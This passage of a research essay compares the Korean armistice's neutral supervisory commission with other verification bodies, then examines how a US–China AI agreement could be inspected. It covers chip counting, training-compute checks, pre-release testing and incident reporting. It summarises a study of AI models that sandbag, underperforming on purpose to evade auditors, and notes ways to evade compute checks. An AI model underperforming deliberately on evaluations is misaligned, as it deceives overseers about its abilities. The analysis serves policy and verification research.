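Poland had not split, so North Korea needed another argument for expelling its delegation. After withdrawing from the Military Armistice Commission in April 1994, it said that the NNSC could not exist because the Military Armistice Commission had disappeared. In January 1995 it told the Poles to leave by 28 February. They protested by wearing civilian clothes and refusing to shave, but left on the deadline. China, which had withdrawn from the Military Armistice Commission in December 1994, refused to let them work from Beijing.

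Poland had lost the confidence of the side that nominated it, although both countries were still neutral under paragraph 37, which required only that they had stayed out of the fighting in Korea. A state chosen to judge between the United States and China could also lose a party's confidence if its alliances changed.

Realignment was probably not North Korea's only motive. It also wanted to replace the armistice with a peace treaty signed with the United States alone, and in January 1994 it had asked the Americans to agree to the withdrawal of the whole commission from Panmunjom. More loyal neutrals might therefore have lost their places too. But its suggestion of Finland or Cuba implies that at the end of 1992 it could still imagine keeping the commission with a different member.

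The southern side now defended the two members whose inspectors it had removed from its ports in 1956. In February 1995 the UN commander, General Gary Luck, asked fourteen governments whose troops had fought under the UN Command to protest against Poland's removal. He also wrote to the Chinese and North Korean commanders.

After North Korea expelled its delegation, Poland kept its seat by sending officers through South Korea with the southern side's help. Its member and a secretary made 13 trips to Panmunjom between April 1995 and January 1999, usually for five to ten days, to sign records and approve agendas. Poland now supplied the northern half of the commission, which could not take decisions without a member from the northern side's nominees.

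### What the remaining officers do

Swedish and Swiss officers stayed in their camp on the southern side of the line, with five from each country there in 2006. The commission held its 3,000th meeting on 23 January 2007, while North Korean soldiers watched through binoculars. Two days later its members reviewed the UN Command's reports for the previous six months and found no violations, but North Korea had sent no reports.

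The UN Command has also given them new work, some of it close to inspection. After North Korean boats sank a South Korean naval vessel in June 2002, Polish, Swedish and Swiss officers watched the salvage operation at the UN Command's request. The UN Command based its request on paragraph 28, the clause on special inspections that the northern side had blocked in 1954. The officers also interviewed two North Korean soldiers who had defected, one in March 2002 and the other in June 2005, to check that they were staying in the South by choice. In late 2005 the UN Command added helicopter flights over the demilitarized zone to the officers' tasks. In March 2006 the officers observed an American and South Korean exercise involving more than 100,000 troops and concluded that it was purely defensive.

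These tasks give the southern side a witness if North Korea accuses it of preparing an attack. But the officers see only what the southern side invites them to see, and North Korea has treated the commission as non-existent since 1995. Their findings therefore carry little weight with North Korea, the government most likely to doubt the southern side's word.

The member states still defend the commission. In a joint statement of June 2017, they said it remains important for maintaining the armistice and for "promoting transparency and confidence" on both sides of the line. Stanislaw Pawlak, who served in the Polish delegation in 1957 and later became an international judge, quotes the statement in his chapter of Hays and Polišenská's volume. He concedes that the commission never fully carried out its mandate, and blames the two armies rather than its members.

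Sweden joined NATO on 7 March 2024, so it is a treaty ally of the United States, and an American general commands the forces that Swedish officers observe. This does not disqualify Sweden under paragraph 37, and Poland has kept its seat since joining NATO in 1999. But of the three states still on the commission, only Switzerland is not a military ally of the United States.

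## Whether a tie-breaking member or a professional staff prevents deadlock

James Lee complained that the supervisory commission had no referee. A simple remedy would be to add a member from neither camp and let the majority decide. A more thorough one would be to replace national officers with judges, or with inspectors employed by an international organisation. Governments have tried all of these. The six bodies below differ from the supervisory commission in who sat on them, how they decided and what they could see.

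| Body | Members | How it decides or decided | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, Korea, 1953–54 | Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia, with India in the chair | Majority | It held the prisoners itself |
| Indochina commission for Vietnam, 1954–73 | India in the chair, Canada, Poland | Majority, but unanimity on the gravest violations | Teams at named entry points, dependent on the two armies |
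| Vietnam commission, 1973–75 | Canada (then Iran), Hungary, Indonesia, Poland | Unanimity | Teams at places the parties agreed on |
| Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, from 1981 | Three Iranian, three American and three third-country judges | Majority | None needed, since the parties file documents |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Professional staff and a board of 35 states | Staff report, then the board votes by majority | Inspections under an agreement with each state |
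| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Professional staff and a council of 41 states | Staff report, then states vote, usually by two-thirds | Inspections under the treaty |

### An Indian umpire in Korea

The Repatriation Commission, which took custody of prisoners who refused to go home, is the closest comparison, because the same armies set it up at the same talks with the same four member states, plus India. The UN Command handed over 22,604 prisoners and the northern side 359. Officers from the prisoners' own side had 90 days to visit them and explain their right to return, in meetings called "explanations". A political conference was to settle the future of those who still refused.

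India had much more than a casting vote on the repatriation commission. The *Agreement on the Terms of Reference for the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission*, as printed in *People's China* (1953), also made India's representative the commission's executive agent and had India alone supply the guards. The army that had held the prisoners had to withdraw from the camps. The commission therefore controlled the people it was responsible for, whereas the inspectors at Uiju could not obtain a flight log.

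The Polish and Czechoslovak members behaved much as their colleagues did on the supervisory commission. The historian Milada Polišenská, who used Czech archives for her chapter in Hays and Polišenská's volume, found that the Czechoslovak delegation consulted China on every question through its embassy in Beijing and called the Swedes and Swiss "opponents". The delegation's head, Ladislav Šimovič, boasted to Prague that he and the Poles had defeated a Swedish and Swiss proposal after 27 rounds of voting. Those votes would have ended in ties on a four-member commission, but here each pair could try to win over a fifth member.

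The Swedes and Swiss were less predictable. In September 1953 the UN Command objected to northern observers at the handover of prisoners, and all five members told it that it had misread the terms. In October all five approved a letter telling General Clark that they would not treat it as settled that the prisoners had made their choice months earlier. Both episodes are in the United Nations' *Reports of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission* (1954). On the questions that divided the two pairs, India sided with each in turn:

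| Question | India agreed with | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to break up the prisoners' organisations (September 1953) | Sweden and Switzerland | The organisations stayed |
| Whether the northern side could insist on addressing particular prisoners (October) | Sweden and Switzerland | Poland and Czechoslovakia walked out |
| Whether to report that prisoners had not been free to choose (December) | Poland and Czechoslovakia | Sweden and Switzerland wrote their own report |
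| Whether anyone could lawfully release the prisoners yet (January 1954) | Poland and Czechoslovakia | The UN Command released them |

India would not use its deciding vote to force prisoners to hear the northern officers. On 16 October, Korean prisoners in two compounds refused to come out. The Indian commander estimated that forcing them out would cause 300 or 400 casualties, and asked for instructions. The Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted him to go ahead. The Swedes and Swiss objected, and the Swiss member warned that Switzerland might leave the commission. The Indian delegation believed that the terms permitted force, so it could have formed a three-to-two majority with the Poles and Czechoslovaks. But the chairman, Lieutenant-General K. S. Thimayya, wanted all five members to share responsibility for any deaths. The Poles and Czechoslovaks answered, correctly, that the terms required only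 a majority. India's soldiers would have had to do the shooting, however, and the commander called off the operation.

Two days later India, Sweden and Switzerland decided that the northern side should carry on with the Chinese prisoners, who were willing to attend. The northern side insisted on the Koreans. The Polish and Czechoslovak members walked out when a letter informing the northern side of the decision came to a vote, and the commission never sent it. The terms set no quorum, but two members could evidently hold up a majority by leaving.

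Explanations took place on only about ten of the ninety days, mostly because prisoner leaders refused to bring their men out. The commission's guards intercepted letters suggesting that a headquarters in Seoul, under South Korea's provost marshal, was directing the prisoners' organisations. More than 600 prisoners chose to go home while in the commission's custody.

On 24 December the commission adopted an interim report by three votes to none, with Sweden and Switzerland abstaining. The majority wrote that a prisoner who wanted to go home had to seek it secretly and "in fear of his life". The Swedes and Swiss attached a separate report, in which they argued that the prisoners who did go home showed that there had been opportunities to apply. Jan Stenström, the Swedish member, had wanted a short report that blamed neither side. The same disagreement on the supervisory commission would have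 produced a tie and probably no official finding, whereas this commission issued a finding against the southern side, with a dissent that readers could compare with it.

The finding did not change what happened to the prisoners. The political conference never met, and the members disagreed about what the terms then required. The majority held that nobody could release the prisoners until the explanations and the conference had finished. The Swedes and Swiss held that the commission had to declare the prisoners civilians after 120 days. The wording favours the Swedes and Swiss, since it covers prisoners for whom the conference had not agreed on another outcome. But the terms gave the commission final authority to interpret them, as both delegations conceded.

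On 20 and 21 January 1954, Thimayya's troops returned 21,805 prisoners to the UN Command instead of releasing them or continuing to hold them. The majority then resolved that releasing them would break the armistice, but the UN Command released them two days later. The northern side protested that the return of the prisoners had left the terms "completely wrecked".

The commission also tried and failed to put prisoners on trial for murdering others who had wanted to go home. The northern side held back prosecution witnesses from one court martial because it objected to American defence lawyers. At another, the UN Command had released the defence witnesses and would not bring them back. In February the commission handed the seventeen accused men and their case files to the UN Command.

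India's record suggests how the supervisory commission might have worked with a fifth member. India asked for unanimity when hundreds of people might die, and a visit to an airfield carried no such risk. An Indian member would probably have voted to send the team to Uiju promptly and to report that the northern side had refused to show the flight log. But Thimayya's commission could not make either army produce a witness outside the commission's custody, and an Indian vote at Panmunjom probably could not have produced the log either.

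### A third member in Indochina, and then a fourth

The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954, "The World and Japan" Database), which ended France's war there, applied the Korean rules again but with a different commission. It allowed each side to rotate troops man for man, up to 15,500 arrivals a quarter, and to replace weapons piece for piece. Inspection teams would check arrivals at seven entry points in each half of the country, and each side had to give two days' notice of shipments. The agreement also banned unassembled parts, the form in which the UN Command said fighters had reached Uiju.

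India chaired the supervising commission, with Canada and Poland as the other members. Most decisions needed only a majority, so India could decide when Canada and Poland disagreed. But the negotiators required unanimity on violations that might restart the war, such as an army's refusal to regroup or its entry into the other side's zone, so India could not break ties on these. If the members disagreed about such a violation, they sent majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva conference.

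In his introduction to *Supervising a Peace That Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert), Brendan Kelly writes that Canada's government found the invitation to take the job unexpected and unwelcome, but impossible to avoid.

The Vietnam commission's best-known contested decision came in June 1962, when India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was sending men and weapons into the south to support the insurgency there. They also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting large amounts of American military aid, and that it had in effect entered a military alliance with the United States. Poland dissented from the finding against the north. The Korean supervisory commission, which was evenly split, never reached a similar decision.

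In February 1965 India sided with Poland instead, and the two reported American and South Vietnamese bombing of the north. Canada objected that the report ignored what the north had done to provoke the bombing. A tie-breaking member that sides with each party in turn is harder to dismiss as partisan, though each side could still dismiss the report that went against it.

Neither report slowed the war. The commission sent them to the joint chairs of the Geneva conference, Britain and the Soviet Union, which supported opposite sides. Infiltration and American aid both grew after 1962. The third member had enabled the commission to say who was breaking the agreement, but no government able to stop the violations was willing to act on its findings.

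When the United States, North Vietnam and the two rival South Vietnamese authorities signed a peace agreement in Paris in January 1973, they returned to a four-member supervisory commission. Article 18 of the *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (CVCE, 1973) named Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland as members, with a rotating chair, and required the commission to work by "consultations and unanimity". The parties' own Four-Party Joint Military Commission also needed unanimity, and it referred the disputes it could not settle to the four-state commission. If the four states disagreed, they could forward their separate views, but these did not count as reports of the commission.

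Canada soon quarrelled with the two communist members, Hungary and Poland, because it wanted the commission to report that North Vietnamese troops were still moving south and they would not agree. Canadian delegates complained to the press instead. On 30 May 1973 their foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, announced that Canada would leave. Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973) records Sharp telling reporters that a commission could help police an agreement if the parties were sincere, but had "no chance of enforcing" one. Iran took Canada's place, and North Vietnam conquered the south in April 1975.

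Sharp blamed the parties rather than the voting rule. The earlier commission's record partly supports that view, since it could reach findings by majority vote and the war went on regardless. But the unanimity rule deprived other governments of an official account of the violations, which the earlier commission had given them in 1962.

### Judges named by the two governments

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal is strong evidence that members chosen by hostile parties can still decide cases. Algeria brokered the January 1981 deal that created the tribunal and freed the American hostages in Tehran. The tribunal sits in The Hague and hears claims by citizens and companies of each country against the other's government, as well as some disputes between the two governments. Iran and the United States each name three of its nine judges, and those six choose the remaining three from other countries.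 If they cannot agree, an outside appointing authority chooses, so neither government can stop the tribunal by refusing to approve a neutral judge.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal sent most cases to a chamber of three judges: one Iranian, one American and one from a third country. Any two could make an award. The Iranian and American judges often voted for their own side, but neither could prevent a decision by refusing to join it, and the tribunal issued awards even when an Iranian judge declined to sign.

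The third-country judge still needed one other vote, which gave the judges named by the parties some influence over the size of an award. In one 1983 case the American judge Howard Holtzmann joined an award he considered inadequate, on the principle that "something is better than nothing". Judges can compromise over money, since one who thinks a company deserves ten million dollars may settle for six. There was no comparable middle position on whether a fighter had reached Uiju before or after 27 July 1953.

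The tribunal also needed little from either government once it had the papers in a case. It ruled on contracts, expropriations and unpaid bills using documents that the claimants usually already had, so it did not have to inspect Iranian military sites. It also did not have to persuade Iran to pay each time, because the 1981 settlement had put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account that paid successful American claimants. Iran had promised to top up the account when it fell below $500 million.

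The judges' nationality caused trouble at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. In 1982 Iran accused the Swedish judge Nils Mangård of bias and tried to remove him, but the appointing authority rejected the attempt. In September 1984 two Iranian judges physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal, and its work stopped for months until Iran replaced both attackers. The tribunal later finished nearly all of its almost 4,000 private claims and awarded Americans more than two billion dollars.

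Iran kept taking part through all this partly because the settlement had released much of its frozen money and American courts had suspended the lawsuits against it that the tribunal replaced. If Iran had walked out, its opponents could still have been paid from the account in The Hague. North Korea faced no comparable risk when it withheld a flight log.

### Inspectors who report before the states vote

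The members of the Korean supervisory commission had to vote to send out a mobile team before it could investigate. At the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspectors who work for the organisation instead of a government collect the evidence and write the report, and member states vote afterwards on what it means. Soviet negotiators distrusted this sort of arrangement, and in 1961 they proposed that a test-ban inspectorate have three heads, one from each bloc.

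The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its director general reports suspected breaches to its 35-state board, which decides by majority vote whether a state has failed to comply and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Because the agency cannot punish violators, Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that critics are wrong to judge it by how many states have acquired the bomb. They argue it should instead be judged by whether it exposes violations in a way that other governments can act on. By that standard, they say, the agency failed in Iraq before 1991, when it missed a secret weapons programme, but succeeded in North Korea.

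In 1992 the agency's inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two undeclared sites and showed the board American satellite pictures of them. North Korea refused, accused agency officials of partiality, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board referred the case to the Security Council. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for some years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

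Peh and Park use a lenient test, since an agency passes whenever it reports a violation, even if the violator ends up with the bomb. The Korean supervisory commission still failed it. American officials had pictures and radar tracks in the 1950s but no neutral body that could turn them into a finding. In 1993 the agency could compare American pictures with samples its own staff had taken. Roberts cites Fred Iklé's 1961 argument that the public must see evidence of a violation as "authoritative and impartial". The agency's samples came closer to that standard than a briefing by the accuser, but North Korea could point to its use of American pictures when complaining of bias.

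Iran made a similar accusation in 2025. On 31 May the director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material at three places and had not explained it credibly. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against but had no veto. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials said that Grossi's report was political and gave the attackers a pretext. Grossi replied that the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

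In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law, and the inspectors left. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections might resume. Later that month the UN sanctions on Iran came back into force, and Iran said the Cairo agreement no longer applied. On 20 November the board demanded, again with 19 votes in favour, that Iran account for its enriched uranium without delay, and Iran formally ended the agreement. The agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Its staff and its majority rule had both worked as designed, but Iran still blocked inspections, as both sides had in Korea.

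The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons went furthest in limiting what a deadlocked council could block. Under its treaty, a member state can request a challenge inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within twelve hours to stop it. Inspectors therefore go even if the council ties or votes two-thirds against, whereas a tie on the Korean supervisory commission meant that no team went. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments were unwilling to accuse another state formally or to invite the same treatment in return.

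The hardest dispute at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was over Syria. From 2014 its fact-finding mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used there, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and Russia soon vetoed the investigation's renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the organisation's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify those responsible. Russia called this illegitimate, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame. The vote let the staff take over work that the veto had ended, but it also moved them from fact-finding towards adjudication, where charges of partisanship are harder to answer.

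Those charges centred on Douma, near Damascus, where an attack on 7 April 2018 killed 43 people. The fact-finding mission concluded in 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used chlorine. Two former inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached this conclusion, and leaked documents showed disagreement among its experts. Russia and Syria cited the dispute and the leaks as evidence that the staff had bent the findings to suit Western governments. The organisation's inquiry into the leaks found that both men had breached confidentiality, but this did not resolve their technical objections. A second team examined those objections, along with the theory that someone had staged the scene. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two chlorine cylinders.

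Syria had refused to let this team into the country, so it worked from samples, images, witnesses and outside experts. By then the member states had already suspended Syria's voting rights over earlier attacks, in an April 2021 vote of 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions. Neither Syria nor Russia changed its position. The staff still reported and the states still voted despite the accusation of bias, which probably mattered most to governments looking for a reason to abstain.

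### How the parties came to choose these designs

The tribunal and the two organisations with professional staffs decided far more than the Korean supervisory commission did, but this does not prove that their design was the reason. Governments are more willing to accept a majority vote or a strong inspectorate when they expect the result to be acceptable. Iran and the United States agreed to binding rulings by judges in order to get a wider settlement that both wanted. The Korean belligerents accepted an umpire for a few months of work on a known group of prisoners, but did not want one for the limits on their own armies.

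States also choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Peh and Park call accession a form of screening, because a state that refuses to join, as India did, reveals that it wants to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The agency has therefore mostly inspected states that had already agreed not to build them. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. None of the staffed bodies has had to enforce a limit on the main military forces of two great powers.

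The stakes also differed too much for a count of successes to mean much. A government has very different reasons to cheat over a company's unpaid invoice, a prisoner's wish to go home and a shipment of fighter aircraft. With six cases and at least as many differences between them, no one can isolate the effect of a fifth vote.

The comparison within Korea is the most useful because the same four states served on both commissions under the same armistice. They reached majority findings when India joined them and mostly tied when it did not. But the two commissions had different jobs, and India contributed several thousand soldiers as well as a vote.

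## What an inspector would have to see to check a US–China AI agreement

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not announced any limit on AI that an inspector could check.

### What the two governments have agreed

President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in New York led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). A tariff dispute could therefore interrupt the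 AI talks.

Xi then visited Washington. As the visit ended on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that there was no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced a standing dialogue, due to meet again by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It also announced that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The report of the same agreement by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" throughout (*Urgent*, 2026). The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty would need a single definition of the technology it covers.

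On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was not public how the incident channel would be staffed or how alerts would be handled.

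Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An outsider could hardly check that promise, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program approved its launch.

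Pre-release testing and incident warnings are thus already on the agenda, at least for discussion. Proposals to limit chips and training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, come mainly from researchers. An enforceable agreement might contain all four measures, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

### Two surveys of the methods

Two surveys from 2025 cover much of what researchers have proposed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2025) took three sample policy goals and asked how one country could check another's claims about each. They found that many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but thought that physical access, such as letting inspectors walk through data centres, could often replace them.

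*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of checking that could let states oversee AI work on thousands of advanced chips without learning each other's secrets. The first layer uses security features built into the chips. The next two use separate devices, one that taps the network links between chips and one that measures physical signals such as power use. The last three rely on people, such as employees who report violations.

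The layers are largely independent, so a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. If each layer missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it one time in 64. That calculation doesn't hold if one authority can weaken several layers at once. A government that controls the building can also control the power supply and frighten the employees, much as the northern command in Korea both restricted the inspectors and instructed half of them.

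Satellite photography, physical inspection and interviews already worked in 2025. The chips also had security features, but their makers had designed these mainly to protect a customer's data from the company running the computer, whereas an arms inspector needs protection from the chips' owner. Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the other technologies.

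In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the chip features. Using a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its motherboard, they extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what software they are running. They then used those keys to undermine Nvidia's equivalent protection for AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an inspected government would always have.

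### Counting the chips at a declared site

Suppose China declares that a data centre holds 100,000 AI chips. An inspector would ask the operator for a list of serial numbers and positions, choose entries at random, and check that those chips are where the list says. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The inspector would also pick chips on the floor and look for them on the list, because the more likely fraud is having more chips than declared. Purchase records and electricity bills would be a further check.

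Scher and Thiergart's point about access applies to counting chips. Inspectors need no new technology for this, but the operator has to let them in, and the records that would support the count are scattered among the operator, the chip designer and the factory. Washington knows something about the Nvidia chips that China buys legally. That will matter less if China relies more on its own chips, because the records of those are in China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, while they built up a domestic supply.

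Even a count of working Chinese-made chips would show Washington how effective its export controls were. A floor plan of an American site could help a saboteur, and many such sites also serve government customers. But inspectors could count chips without learning what the chips were computing, and the operator could cover everything except the serial numbers. The Korean armistice made a similar compromise over secret equipment.

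A violator might move chips out before a visit, or move chips between sites so that inspectors counted them twice and overlooked missing ones. Seals, unique tags and simultaneous visits would make this harder. A violator may find it easier to change the chips' design. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections to other chips to stay within the rules. When Washington tightened the rules the next year, Nvidia produced the H20. An agreement that covered only chips above a certain performance level would encourage the same response.

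If the agreement required counting every chip, the two sides would need a way to convert between different types. A Huawei processor may do more arithmetic than an Nvidia one but still train a model more slowly because of its memory, its software or its links to other chips. The officers in Korea had the same difficulty with replacement aircraft under paragraph 13(d).

### Checking that nobody trained above a limit

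To show that no training run exceeded a limit, a developer would have to account for what its chips did over months. The useful records are logs of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, power readings, and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The developer holds most of these records, but if it rents its chips, the cloud company holds some too.

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check such records. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the part of a model in its memory. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would keep a full transcript of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, read the stored fingerprints, and ask the developer to show which declared run each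 came from. They would then repeat short stretches of those runs to confirm the transcripts were genuine.

The scheme depends on the developer being unable to alter the fingerprints, which is the kind of protection that TEE.fail attacked. Someone would also have to rerun part of the training with the developer's data and model, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The rerun would therefore have to happen on a computer that both sides trusted to reveal only whether the results matched.

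Records alone are weaker evidence because they can be forged. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer could keep a log of the intermediate steps of training to prove that it had trained a model. Within about two years, other researchers had found ways to forge such logs with less effort than honest training takes.

Cryptography can prove a claim about training without revealing anything else, but it was very slow when the surveys appeared. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and colleagues, 2024) took 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters, the numbers a model learns. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a single step of a model with a trillion parameters would take almost three years to prove, and training takes many thousands of steps. Faster methods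 and more hardware would reduce this time.

A violator could report training on declared chips as other work, such as answering customers' questions. Power readings may expose this, because thousands of chips training one model tend to speed up and slow down together, but the operator could run pointless calculations to hide the pattern. A violator could also divide the training among several sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect led the training of a 10-billion-parameter model on computers spread over three continents. That model was small by the standards of the leading companies, and training a much larger one this way would be harder.

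The two sides could also disagree in good faith about what counts as part of a training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for training its V3 model in 2024, but excluded the earlier research and experiments. A model may also train on text that another model wrote, and a strict count would include the compute used to generate that text, as the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do. Under the same guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A US–China agreement would need to settle the same questions before anyone began measuring.

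### The unwatched border

All of these checks take place at declared sites. In the Korean comparison, declared data centres correspond to the ports, and undeclared ones to the border crossings that had no inspectors. As the formula for detection at the ports implied, more careful inspection of declared sites cannot catch a violation that happens entirely elsewhere.

Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which an American executive order of 2023 required developers to report their training runs. Developers of the largest models have probably passed it already, so a real limit might be higher. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 could manage in practice:

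| Chips used for a secret run | Where they are | Days to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Inspectors miscounted a declared site of 100,000 by 1% | 2,890 (almost eight years) |
| 20,000 | An undeclared site | 145 |
| 100,000 | An undeclared site | 29 |

An error of 1% at the declared site would hardly matter, but an undeclared site a fifth as large could break the limit in five months, even if the inspectors had counted every declared chip correctly. Newer, faster chips would shorten all these times.

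A data centre is harder to hide than a crate in a railway tunnel. With their servers and cooling, 20,000 chips of this kind would draw about 30 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI has used building permits and satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the power use of the largest AI data centres. But 30 megawatts is also normal for a commercial data centre, so a picture of the cooling equipment wouldn't show whether the building held AI chips. An operator could also make the power use harder to notice by putting the chips beside a smelter or another plant that already uses a lot of electricity.

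Inspectors could look for the chips earlier, at the factory. Shavit proposed tracking chips from manufacture because very few companies can make advanced ones, whereas an army in Korea could bring in rifles from many places. But intermediaries can defeat a factory's own controls. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, supplied parts that ended up in Huawei's AI processors through another customer, and stopped supplying that customer in 2024. China would also have to open its own factories to inspectors, and their yield of usable chips is closely guarded.

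Neither side has a reliable starting count of AI chips, and the armistice had the same defect. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025, for the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, seven times the number at the undeclared site in the example. A Chinese official who wanted to declare every chip in the country might be unable to find them all, because the owners of smuggled chips would have to admit how they got them.

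In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could help show which country a chip is in, partly by timing the chip's messages to Nvidia's servers. Installation would be optional, so a smuggler would not install it. China would also have to trust an American company's account of where China's chips were. A few months earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied.

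Chips in third countries are another problem. The American restrictions of 16 November cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A developer trying to evade inspection at home could rent in a country that had not signed the agreement, just as the UN Command could have stored munitions on a Japanese island outside the Korean commission's reach.

### Checking that a model passed through testing

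A developer could give a testing body the fingerprint of a model when testing begins, and an inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale. A match would mean the developer had released the same file it submitted. Test results and dated correspondence would show whether the testing took place before the release.

This comparison is easier to make for countries whose companies publish their models. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and calculate its fingerprint. The leading American companies keep their models on their own computers and sell only the output, so an inspector would need access to those computers to know which file was producing it. The imbalance in Korea was the opposite, because at first the inspectors could see far more in the south than in the north.

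The model that inspectors test could differ from the one a company releases. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model to a public ranking that differed from the version people could download. LMArena, which ran the ranking, complained that Meta should have made this clearer. This case concerned marketing, not a treaty. Developers also change models constantly after release, and a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools, even if its file stays the same. The agreement would have to define how much change requires a new test, and whether a model used only inside a company counts as released.

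Testing also exposes both the developer's and the tester's secrets. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers may need to retrain it, which requires access to the model itself. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to fail them.

Deliberate failure by an AI model is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably pick these out. Retraining a model on a single correct example brought out its full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, which made them look as if they had. Inspectors who could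 only ask a model questions would be in a worse position than the second team.

Even with an identical file and an honest developer, the two governments might disagree about whether the tests were good enough. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The center found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. It also scored how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. A Chinese expert could check the first result by repeating the experiment, but the second depends on whose account of politics is correct, so retesting would not settle a disagreement about it.

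### Checking that a side reported an incident

To verify the incident channel, an inspector would have to establish that no serious incident had gone unreported. The channel looks like the easiest part of the agenda to check, since each side will know which warnings it has received. But the evidence of unreported incidents is in the security logs and internal messages of private companies, which are under no obligation to show them to a foreign government.

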